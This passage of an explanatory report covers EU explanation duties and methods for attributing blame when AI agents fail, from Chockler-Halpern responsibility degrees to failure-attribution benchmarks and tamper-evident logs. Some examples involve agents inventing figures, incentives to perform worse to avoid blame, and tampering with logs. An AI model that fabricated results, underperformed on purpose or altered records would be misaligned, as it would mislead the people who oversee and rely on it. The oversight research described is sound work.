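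Under the Court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the credit agency, not the phone operator, had to explain the score. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Without this rule, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the operator could say that it did not know how the score was calculated.

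If the benefits office runs its model itself, it is probably the controller and would owe the explanation. The office could reply that a clerk reviewed the file, so the decision was not solely automated. The claimant could answer that the office drew strongly on the score. But SCHUFA was about contracts, and a court might not extend that ruling to an office where three parties can object.

### The duties in the AI Act

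The EU's AI Act deals with this problem more directly, through two complementary duties. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's abilities and limits and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Under Article 86, the deployer must give a person affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

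A person can invoke Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not AI used as a safety component in infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can create exceptions.

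An unofficial guide, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, notes that the right applies even if a human took part in the decision. The clerk's involvement would therefore not exempt the benefits office. Since the office would have to explain the model's role in the procedure, it should also have to disclose the two-objection rule. The claimant could not demand an explanation from the supplier, which owes information only to the office.

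The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed some of these duties. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general starting date, still 2 August 2026 according to the updated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

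Deployers have formally been required to give explanations since August, but their suppliers' duty to provide the information needed for those explanations begins sixteen months later. Until then, deployers have to obtain it by contract.

Article 86 may also have little force at present. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, the Act generally applies only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A deployer could therefore argue that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation yet. Until courts settle the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

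The amendment also strengthened the European Commission's AI Office, a more expert body for companies to answer to. The Office can order companies under its direct supervision to explain their AI systems and preserve relevant data. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that gives incomplete answers during an inspection.

### Agents that take many steps

Most of these methods and laws are designed for systems that take in data and produce one result. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a true explanation of the last one can be useless.

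Suppose the benefits office replaces its robot, model and clerk with a single language-model agent. The agent finds that a document is missing, writes to the claimant at an address from an old record, waits two weeks and closes the claim. If the claimant asks why, the agent can correctly report that it received no reply. The counterfactual explanation, that a reply would have kept the claim open, is also true. But neither explanation mentions the mistake, which was using the old address.

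Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, argue that existing methods are too narrow for such agents because they explain only the underlying model. They say an explanation must also cover the context, what the agent had learned earlier, how its actions affected one another and what limits it was under. It must also separate causes from coincidences. For example, the agent may have looked up the claimant's bank details just before closing the claim without those details influencing its decision.

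Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *XABPs*, provide a useful list of what might need explaining. They study autonomous business processes, in which AI carries out a whole piece of office work with little or no human involvement. They distinguish four subjects of explanation, which in this example would lead to the following questions:

- **The individual case:** why did the agent write to that address and close the claim after two weeks?
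- **The design of the process:** why is there a two-week deadline?
- **The AI component:** why did the model choose the older record?
- **The agent's permissions:** why may it close a claim without asking a clerk?

Standard explainable AI explains only the model. The deadline and the permission matter more for accountability because someone at the office chose them and can be asked to defend them.

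People also need explanations in different forms and at different times. The claimant needs a simple reason, while an auditor needs to see which rules the agent applied at each step. A clerk who gets an explanation while the agent is still working could use it to prevent the harm, but after that an explanation can only help to repair it.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes another way to examine a course of action, which is to measure how much power an agent had over a harmful outcome and how closely its behaviour resembles that of an agent trying to cause that outcome. If the evidence from one incident is inconclusive, investigators generate similar scenarios and examine the agent's behaviour in those too. This could help distinguish a car that could not avoid hitting a pedestrian from one that did little to avoid it. The method requires a mathematical model of the agent's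 surroundings, which is more feasible for a street crossing than for an office and its emails.

The proposals for business processes are mostly research agendas. Calvanese and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how long to keep explanations and how to stop them from leaking personal data or business secrets. Agents that modify themselves add another difficulty, because they may work differently by the time someone asks about a decision.

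Fettke and colleagues do sketch one working case, in which a language-model agent rates prospective suppliers from 0 to 10 on price (30 per cent of the total), timeline (25), compliance (25) and reputation (20). In their sample explanation, a logistics company receives 5, 4, 3 and 4, for a total of 4.05, below the pass mark of 5. The explanation lists the missing certificates and other weaknesses. According to the explanation, fixing compliance would raise the total to 6.3.

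That figure is impossible under the agent's own scoring rule, because even a perfect 10 for compliance would bring the total to only 5.8. The advice is still reasonable, since 5.8 would be a pass, but the explanation presents the wrong number as the result of a causal analysis. The company could find the error with simple arithmetic if it had been told the weights.

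## The view that records and tests serve accountability better than explanations

The logistics company that failed the supplier rating needed the weights more than a better explanation. Some computer scientists and lawyers think records and tests are often a better basis for accountability than explanations. In their view, people mostly owe an account of how they chose, tested and used an agent, which they can give without looking inside the model.

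### Information without power

Records alone do not make anyone accountable either. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox (2007) questions the common belief that publishing information makes institutions answer for what they do. Publicity works through shame, so it has little effect on officials who feel none. According to Cranefield and colleagues, Fox reviewed the evidence and concluded that transparency is necessary for accountability but far from sufficient. Even where people have a right to answers, sanctions usually depend on action by another public body. In an evidence review, *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, Zúñiga (2018) also found that the link between transparency and accountability is not always straightforward and depends on whether people design the two to support each other.

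Fox's finding applies to explanations as much as to logs. A claimant who learns that a recent move added 12 points to a risk score gains little if no one has to justify adding them. How much a log or explanation helps accountability therefore depends on who can demand it and what they can do with it.

### Proving that an organisation followed its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They propose a more modest aim, procedural regularity, which means that an organisation sets a rule before knowing whom it will affect and then applies that same rule in every case.

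Consider a tax authority that uses software to choose whom to audit. It cannot publish its rule, because tax cheats would adapt to it. Even if it did, a taxpayer might suspect that an official had ignored the rule and picked them out on a whim. The authority could deal with both problems in four steps:

1. Before any tax returns arrive, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This is a short code computed from the software, and it works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the authority cannot later substitute a different rule that matches it.
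2. For each taxpayer, it publishes one commitment to the data it used and another to its decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If a taxpayer sues, a court can order the authority to open the commitments and can check the contents against the published codes.

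With commitments alone, a dishonest authority could seal nonsense or destroy the key that opens the envelope. The court would know that the authority had misbehaved but not how, and could assume the worst. The zero-knowledge proof is meant to prevent this.

An authority that picks some tax audits at random could repeat the draw until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software compute all its random choices from one recorded starting number. That number would combine a value from a trusted outsider, a value the authority fixed in advance and the taxpayer's identification number, so that the authority could not steer the outcome.

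These methods suit black boxes because a commitment works on any file, including the numerical settings of a learned model. The benefits office could prove that it had used the same model for every claimant even if nobody understood the model. But a model that keeps learning would need a new commitment after each update, and Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. The proof also does not check whether the data were true, so it would still succeed if someone had typed the claimant's income wrongly.

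### Records of what people decided

Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, extends the idea from software to the people around it. Traceability in his sense requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Lima and colleagues object that he does not give developers a framework they can readily follow. They build instead on reviewability, which Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed in 2021. Reviewability treats automated decision-making as a process that starts before anyone builds a model and continues after the decision. It calls for suitable records at four stages, which in the benefits office might look like this:

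| Stage | What the office would record | What the tribunal could then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the manager bought the model and chose the two-objection rule | Did anyone estimate how many valid claims the rule would refuse? |
| Model building | The supplier's training data and test results | Did the supplier test the model on people who had just moved? |
| Deployment | The model's version, the inputs, the score and what the clerk saw | Did the clerk have enough time and information to object? |
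| Investigation | Earlier complaints and audits, and the office's response | Did the office already know about this kind of error? |

Anyone with the test results could answer the question about the manager's two-objection rule with simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot, the model and the clerk each object to 80 per cent of wrongful refusals, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection were enough to stop a refusal, a wrongful one would get through only when all three missed it, which would happen 0.8 per cent of the time. Under the two-objection rule, a wrongful refusal also gets through when only one of them objects, which raises the figure to 10.4 per cent, thirteen times as high.

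The manager might have a good defence, for instance that a single objection would hold up too many correct refusals. The tribunal could also ask why the office bought a black box. Kroll and colleagues point out that using a system nobody can interpret when an interpretable one was possible is a design choice.

### Checking a contested decision against written norms

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision, but someone who contests the decision wants to know whether it broke a rule. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a "compliance contract", a precise list of the norms a system must satisfy. Lawyers and developers write the list together, preferably with the regulator's approval. If somebody contests a decision, a person or a program checks the record of that decision against the list.

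Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, disregarded that argument. It cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats had sold out and the price range for each class of ticket was comparable to previous years.

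Aler Tubella and colleagues turn these two points into norms that a computer can check. The airline must sell out each price tier before it opens a more expensive one. It must also keep a tier's prices within 30 per cent of the five-year average for the same route and day. To apply the norms, an investigator needs to know when each tier went on sale and sold out, what it cost at each point, and which software version was running, but not why the software raised a price.

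The hard part is then writing the norms. The second norm would forbid a 40 per cent discount, which no passenger would complain about, while allowing increases of nearly a third. If a regulator approves the contract, proof of compliance is enough to dismiss a complaint, so a badly chosen limit would protect the company. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. A duty to take reasonable care is much harder to translate into a norm than a rule of that kind.

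They also suggest that organisations could save money by checking only contested decisions and accepting sanctions for any violations. That may be acceptable for air fares, but it is less acceptable for benefits, since people who wrongly lose them may not know they have grounds to appeal.

### Logs under the AI Act

European law already requires some of these records. The GDPR obliges organisations to document how they process personal data. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, as *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes. Those responsible must document a system's development, capabilities and limitations, including how they checked models and data for bias and errors. They must also build in automatic logging, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

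Six months is short if a claimant needs a year to reach a tribunal, so a careful office would keep its logs longer. The duties also depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and those rules have been postponed.

A legal duty to keep records does not guarantee good ones. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of their organisations, 87 per cent already kept records automatically, but mostly for their own purposes, such as monitoring performance. Sixteen per cent had found problems in their records, such as missing details. Twenty-three respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described staff who changed large amounts of data to meet performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

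The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces, so the percentages are rough. The audit story still shows why logs should be protected from the people they describe. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to each record when it is made would reveal later changes, but it would not reveal that a record was false when it was made.

### Agents built from many parties' components

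An organisation's log may also cover only what happened inside that organisation. Suppose the agent that wrote to a claimant's old address had obtained the address from another agency. The office's log would show where the letter went, but not why the other agency's record was out of date. Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval therefore argue for "decision provenance". According to the summary in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), this means that investigators should follow data across technical and organisational boundaries, from a decision's inputs to its effects, as well as inspecting the model.

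Agents make accountability harder because they often combine one firm's model with another's platform and with "skills", add-ons that strangers may have written. Each part can pass a safety review on its own, yet the combination can break a rule. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want developers to build in a record that covers the whole chain. Besides logging events, it would link every component to the party that built or maintains it and document what each party could have foreseen. It would also produce warnings while the agent is running, so that someone could stop the agent before it did irreversible harm.

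Hu and colleagues measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what everyone did, minus its probability if that party's decisions were neutralised and everything else stayed the same. A party bears a share of the responsibility only if its contribution is above zero and a reasonable actor in its position could have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. Individual shares therefore no longer have to add up to 100 per cent, which avoids the impossibility that Tibebu and Shemtaga derived.

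In the benefits office, the formula gives the clerk and the robot each a contribution of zero, because a lone objection would have changed nothing. But if investigators count the two together as the office's part, neutralising both produces two objections and stops the refusal, so their joint contribution is the maximum. Someone therefore has to decide whom to treat as a single party before calculating contributions, and much of the dispute would be about that decision.

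Hu and colleagues also claim too much in the proposal's worked example. In tests with a web-browsing agent, a monitor learned to treat a badly aimed search early in a task as a warning of likely failure. The researchers attribute such searches to the skill's developer, who they say did not specify what the agent should retrieve. But the warning shows only that failure is likely. Finding the cause from a log is a separate problem, and the fault could equally lie in the model or the user's request.

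Cost is another problem. Hu and colleagues would require developers to test every combination of components that might operate together before deployment. An agent with 20 skills that it can use in any combination has more than a million such combinations. They respond to concerns about cost by arguing that the real obstacle to adopting agents is a lack of trust. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small developer would still have to pay for the tests.

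### How explanations can hide the designers

Robbins points out that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the technology. The benefits office need not explain how a model sorts its incoming post, but it must give reasons for a refusal, even if a clerk made the decision without a computer. This is a good reason to reject a general rule that AI must be explainable, but it does not show that records can replace explanations when the decision is serious.

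Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can work against accountability. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons on which someone acted. A system that gives reasons for its decisions can seem to act on reasons, and therefore to deserve blame. It may also seem more intentional and capable, and psychologists have linked both impressions to stronger blame. People might then blame the machine and focus less on its designers.

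The person affected by the decision can also be blamed. A counterfactual explanation such as "with a lower income, you would have passed" suggests that the claimant had some control over the result, even if they could not have changed anything. Designers choose which explanations people see, so they can exploit both effects. Lima and colleagues connect this to "agency laundering", which means distancing oneself from a questionable act by shifting responsibility for it to an algorithm.

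This could happen in a refusal letter. If an agent writes "I refused your claim because your income was too high", the letter mentions a machine and a claimant but no one at the office. The claimant would have someone to question if the letter named the manager who adopted the model and the two-objection rule.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. The studies that Lima and colleagues cite show that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems give explanations, and only experiments can establish whether explanations increase that blame. Lima and colleagues do not want to abandon explainable AI, which they consider necessary for responsible use. They suggest that explanations could state that the system has no intentions of its own. They also want the law to specify in advance what designers, users and others must answer for.

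Records can also obscure who is responsible. A log entry that reads "agent closed claim" leaves out whoever allowed the agent to close claims without asking a clerk. An organisation can guard against this by naming the responsible people in a log or an explanation.

### What a record leaves out

Defenders of explanation have a strong reply. A log can show that the model received a claimant's data and returned a score of 72, and that the office then followed its procedure, but not whether the reasons for the score were lawful. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit, noting that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy and that proving software matches its specification does not make the specification lawful. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that write software. One definition of traceability includes establishing each element's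 "reason for existing", but the record does not establish whether that reason is good enough.

Suppose the benefits model raises the score of anyone who has recently moved, and most of those people are immigrants. The office would be discriminating against immigrants even though it could prove that it applied the same model to everyone and all its logs would be in order. Changing only the claimant's nationality might leave the score unchanged, as with race in the lender's model.

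Those who favour records can answer that a different test would reveal the pattern. An auditor could compare the rate at which the office wrongly refuses immigrants with the rate for other claimants, without examining how the model works. An explanation of a single refusal might never reveal the pattern, because this kind of discrimination shows up only when someone compares many people. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about individuals who review the decisions in their own cases.

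But the comparison works only if the office knows which claimants are immigrants and somebody thinks to make it, and it does not identify the cause of any difference it finds. Kroll and colleagues themselves consider testing from outside the least powerful way to check software, partly because a tester may see that the output changed without learning why. To decide whether the difference is lawful, the tribunal would probably need to know that recent moves produced it, and whether they predict invalid claims well enough to justify their use. A feature-importance explanation could point to the recent moves, and a further test without that input could confirm that they produced the difference.

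The case for records is therefore strongest in disputes about conduct, such as whether the office tested the model, who chose the two-objection rule and whether staff followed it. Explanations are most useful when the law forbids certain reasons or a claimant needs to know which fact to dispute. Even then the office must have kept good records, because nobody can reliably explain or test a past decision without its inputs and the version of the model that made it.

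## Can a failure be traced to the agent that caused it?

With good records, an investigator can rerun a past decision with one thing changed and see whether the result changes. Researchers use the same idea to work out which of several agents caused a joint task to fail, a problem they call failure attribution. Failure attribution matters for accountability because each agent has a supplier, team or manager behind it, and a tribunal needs to know whom to question first.

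### Causes that change nothing on their own

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. In the benefits office, nobody objected and a lone objection would not have stopped the refusal, so nothing passes this test. That is why Hu and colleagues' formula gave the clerk and the robot a contribution of zero.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by using a definition of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Halpern had developed it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An investigator first builds a model of what each party did and how the outcome depended on it. An act is then a cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

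1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. If certain other facts had been different, the outcome would have depended on this act. Changing those facts must not prevent the outcome by itself.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If someone breaks a bottle by throwing a rock and sneezes at the same time, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter made a difference, since the candidate would still have won 10–1 if one had switched. But if five had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the other six could have reversed it. All eleven votes are therefore causes of the victory. Likewise, the clerk's silence is a cause of the refusal because, if the robot had objected, an objection from the clerk would have stopped the refusal.

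The definition also has to exclude acts that would have done the harm but came too late. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it without hers. The definition gives this answer as long as the model includes whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if two agents each send a command to delete a file and the first command deletes it, a log of the commands makes the agents look equally responsible, so an investigator also needs to know which command took effect.

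### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Calling all eleven voters causes of an 11–0 win doesn't show that each of their votes mattered less than a winning vote in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anyone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

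Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases the investigator allows. It is 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy's rock would have missed, and 1/2 if his perfect aim rules that out.

The degree of responsibility also leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. The investigator calculates it by multiplying the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible by the probability the agent gave that situation, then adding up the results. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

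A doctor who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect has a degree of blame of 0 for a death it causes. If the side effect is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the court should instead use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which give a high degree of blame. The formula works with either set of beliefs. It gives a numerical answer to Matthias's question of whether anyone could have known, but a court still has to decide what a careful person would have believed.

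Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure moral guilt, and their definitions leave out people's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima on any such measure, but judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

### The benefits office in numbers

Under the two-objection rule, the clerk's silence becomes decisive if one other party objects, so *k* is 1 and the clerk's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The robot and the model have the same degree. The three degrees add up to 1.5, which is possible because they are not shares of a single total.

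Researchers often divide responsibility into shares using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is based on all the orders in which the parties could correct their mistakes, one after another. A party's share is the proportion of those orders in which its correction is the one that finally prevents the harm. For example, if there are three parties and stopping a refusal takes two objections, the second party to object always stops it. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

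Now suppose the office lets the clerk stop a refusal alone, while the robot and the model can stop one only together. The same claim arrives and again nobody objects. The clerk's objection alone would have stopped the refusal, so his degree is 1. The robot's objection would have stopped it only if the model had also objected, so the robot's degree is still 1/2, and so is the model's. As for the shares, the clerk stops the refusal in every order except the two in which both machines come before him. In those two, the second machine stops it.

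| Party | Degree if two must object | Share if two must object | Degree if the clerk can act alone | Share if the clerk can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Robot | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Model | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The clerk did the same thing in both cases, but the new rule doubled his degree of responsibility and his share. That is reasonable up to a point, since he could now have saved the claim by himself. The new rule also protects claimants somewhat better. If each party objects to 80 per cent of wrongful refusals, as assumed earlier, 7.2 per cent of them get through instead of 10.4 per cent. But the rule makes the clerk the obvious person to blame, and he could become a moral crumple zone if the office gives him the power to save claims without the time to use it.

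His degree of blame partly reflects this. Suppose he knew that neither machine had objected and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the claim was valid. His degree of blame for the refusal of a valid claim is then 0.05 under the old rule and 0.1 under the new one. If he should have examined the file properly, and doing so would have raised his estimate to 60 per cent, the figures are 0.3 and 0.6. A tribunal that learned he had two minutes per file would probably use the lower figures and then ask who set that limit.

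### Why no method of sharing blame is perfect

Most agents act many times, and each action changes the choices that come later. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to share blame among agents that make such sequences of decisions together. The blame to be shared is the difference between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it should expect from its members' behavior.

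One version of the Shapley value measures, for every possible group of agents, how much better the team would have done if the group's members had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. An agent's blame is a weighted average of how much it adds to this improvement when it joins each group of other agents.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

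- **Efficiency:** the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent gets no blame if improving its behaviour would never help.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if the other agents' behaviour stays the same, an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result.

The conflict appears when two agents, A and B, earn 10 points if both work correctly and nothing otherwise, and A makes a mistake. If B works correctly, improving B would never help, so invariance requires that B get no blame. If B makes a mistake too, the agents are in the same position, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get 5 points of blame. But the team earns nothing either way, so performance monotonicity doesn't allow B's blame to rise from 0 to 5.

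Performance monotonicity matters for incentives, although it may look like the property to give up because B did its job badly in the second case. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents control a vehicle on a grid, and one can override the other's mistakes but incurs a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it correctly understood its partner and responded as well as possible, so an agent trying to avoid blame would have had a reason to perform worse.

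Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. The Banzhaf index, which is closely related to the Shapley value, can assign more blame than there is shortfall. Another method measures only what each agent could have improved alone, so it assigned no blame in a simulation where at least two of four agents had to change. The usual test for a cause gives the same result in the benefits office.

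Investigators rarely know exactly how an agent behaves, so they have to estimate its behavior from records. In the simulations, methods that relied on a single best estimate typically gave some agents too much blame. A more cautious method gives each agent the least blame that fits the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This method leaves more blame unassigned when the evidence is worse.

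The amount of computation also grows quickly with the size of the team. The Shapley formula covers 16 groups for four agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty, and the best possible behaviour has to be calculated for each group. The simulations had two and four agents. The method also needs a model of how every action affects the world, which is available for a grid but not for an office full of emails.

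### Finding the mistake in a log

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers usually read the log to find out why. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could do this for them. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions about the real world. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. An error was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors met this definition, the earliest was used.

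Experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best method for identifying the agent gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right in 53.5 per cent of cases. Showing the model one step at a time worked better for finding the step, but it was right in only 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

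Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 67 per cent of Who&When's shorter logs and 82 per cent of its longer ones. It found the right step in 51 per cent of the shorter logs and 36 per cent of the longer ones. These tests used only part of the benchmark. Judging by the percentages, there were 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so one longer log changes the score by about 3.6 percentage points.

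Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models as they read the logs. On the shorter logs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 identified the right step in 14 per cent of cases with the best prompt, while a classifier reading the same model's activity found it in 48 per cent. They conclude that models contain information about failures that does not appear in their answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from their having picked up which kinds of step the experts tended to blame. A classifier reached 37 per cent even when reading the activity of a model with half a billion parameters.

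### Fuller logs and more than one right answer

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the prompts and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When impossible for a developer to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has full traces of 220 failed runs. Given these traces and the correct answer to the task, an AI judge that could search the trace named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. When the judge saw only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the judge rerun parts of a task raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3 per cent.

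Chen and colleagues also use a different rule for deciding which agent is at fault. Suppose a research agent invents a figure and a second agent, assigned to check figures, fails to catch it. Who&When's rule holds the research agent responsible because its error came first. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible because the task could still have succeeded until the checker failed. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, both agents have a degree of responsibility of 1, since either could have prevented the failure alone. If different firms supplied the agents, the choice of rule determines which firm the customer complains to.

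Experts disagree even when they work from the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to go through 289 logs and mark every step that contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will see an attempt to write code as a mistake, while another sees it as reasonable.

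Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and scores models from 0 to 1 on how closely their rankings match. On logs from a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On logs from automatically generated systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were by accepting only one answer. They are probably right. A ranked list of suspicious steps is useful to a developer, who can check them all, but less useful to a tribunal, because a supplier can point to an expert who did not mark its agent's step.

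### BLADE

A mistake often passes through several agents before anyone notices it, so an investigator has to separate the agent that made it from those that repeated it. In one log, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, present a method for such cases. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text, in three stages:

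1. For each step in the log, Jev estimates which earlier steps it relied on, repeated, contradicted or repaired.
2. For each step's one or two likeliest sources, Jev judges how the agent used the information. The agent may have used it faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, or passed on an error that was already there.
3. Jev reads the whole log again together with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one without a finding against it.

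Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs, without giving it the correct answers. Some came from Who&When, where the agents made their own mistakes, and the rest from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers planted the errors. The table compares BLADE with giving Jev the whole log. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Failed runs | Errors | BLADE: agent | BLADE: step | Whole log: agent | Whole log: step |
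|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | 58.6 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 24.1 |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 66.7 | 54.0 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 52.6 |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4 | 65.4 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Average of the five | | 66.8 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 52.0 |

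BLADE matched or beat seven other methods that also used Jev at identifying the step that caused a failure, on all five sets. Much of the gain came from examining how agents used their sources. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. The whole analysis cost about $1.90, so a company could afford to run it on every failure.

The averages combine natural and planted errors, but accuracy differs widely between the two. BLADE found the decisive step in 31 per cent of the natural failures from Who&When's hand-built system, Magentic-One, and in 81 per cent of the planted failures from the same system. Differences in the tasks and the length of the logs may explain some of this gap. But a planted error also has a known position and a single culprit, which real failures often lack. Guo and colleagues had to delete data from the Magentic-One logs that would have revealed the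 planted step in 636 of 811 runs.

BLADE identifies the wrong agent in at least a third of natural failures. A developer can tolerate that error rate because a wrong lead wastes only some time, but a tribunal would need other evidence before ordering a supplier to pay.

### AUDITA

Suppliers who might have to pay also have a reason to tamper with the log. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system, AUDITA, designed to produce verdicts that hold up even then. They have in mind factories and warehouses where AI systems command fleets of robots. AUDITA works as follows:

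1. **Record.** Every agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in order, so that any later change is detectable.
2. **Filter.** After an accident, AUDITA discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, like Billy's throw.
3. **Grade.** It calculates Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for the rest. This includes failures to act, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.
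4. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal makes the harm less likely.
5. **Verdict.** For each party, it reports what duties the party had, whether the party broke them, whether that made a difference and how serious the harm was.

An investigation that judges duty separately from causation can find that a party caused harm while following every rule, or broke a rule without affecting the outcome. Naming a single culprit doesn't make these distinctions.

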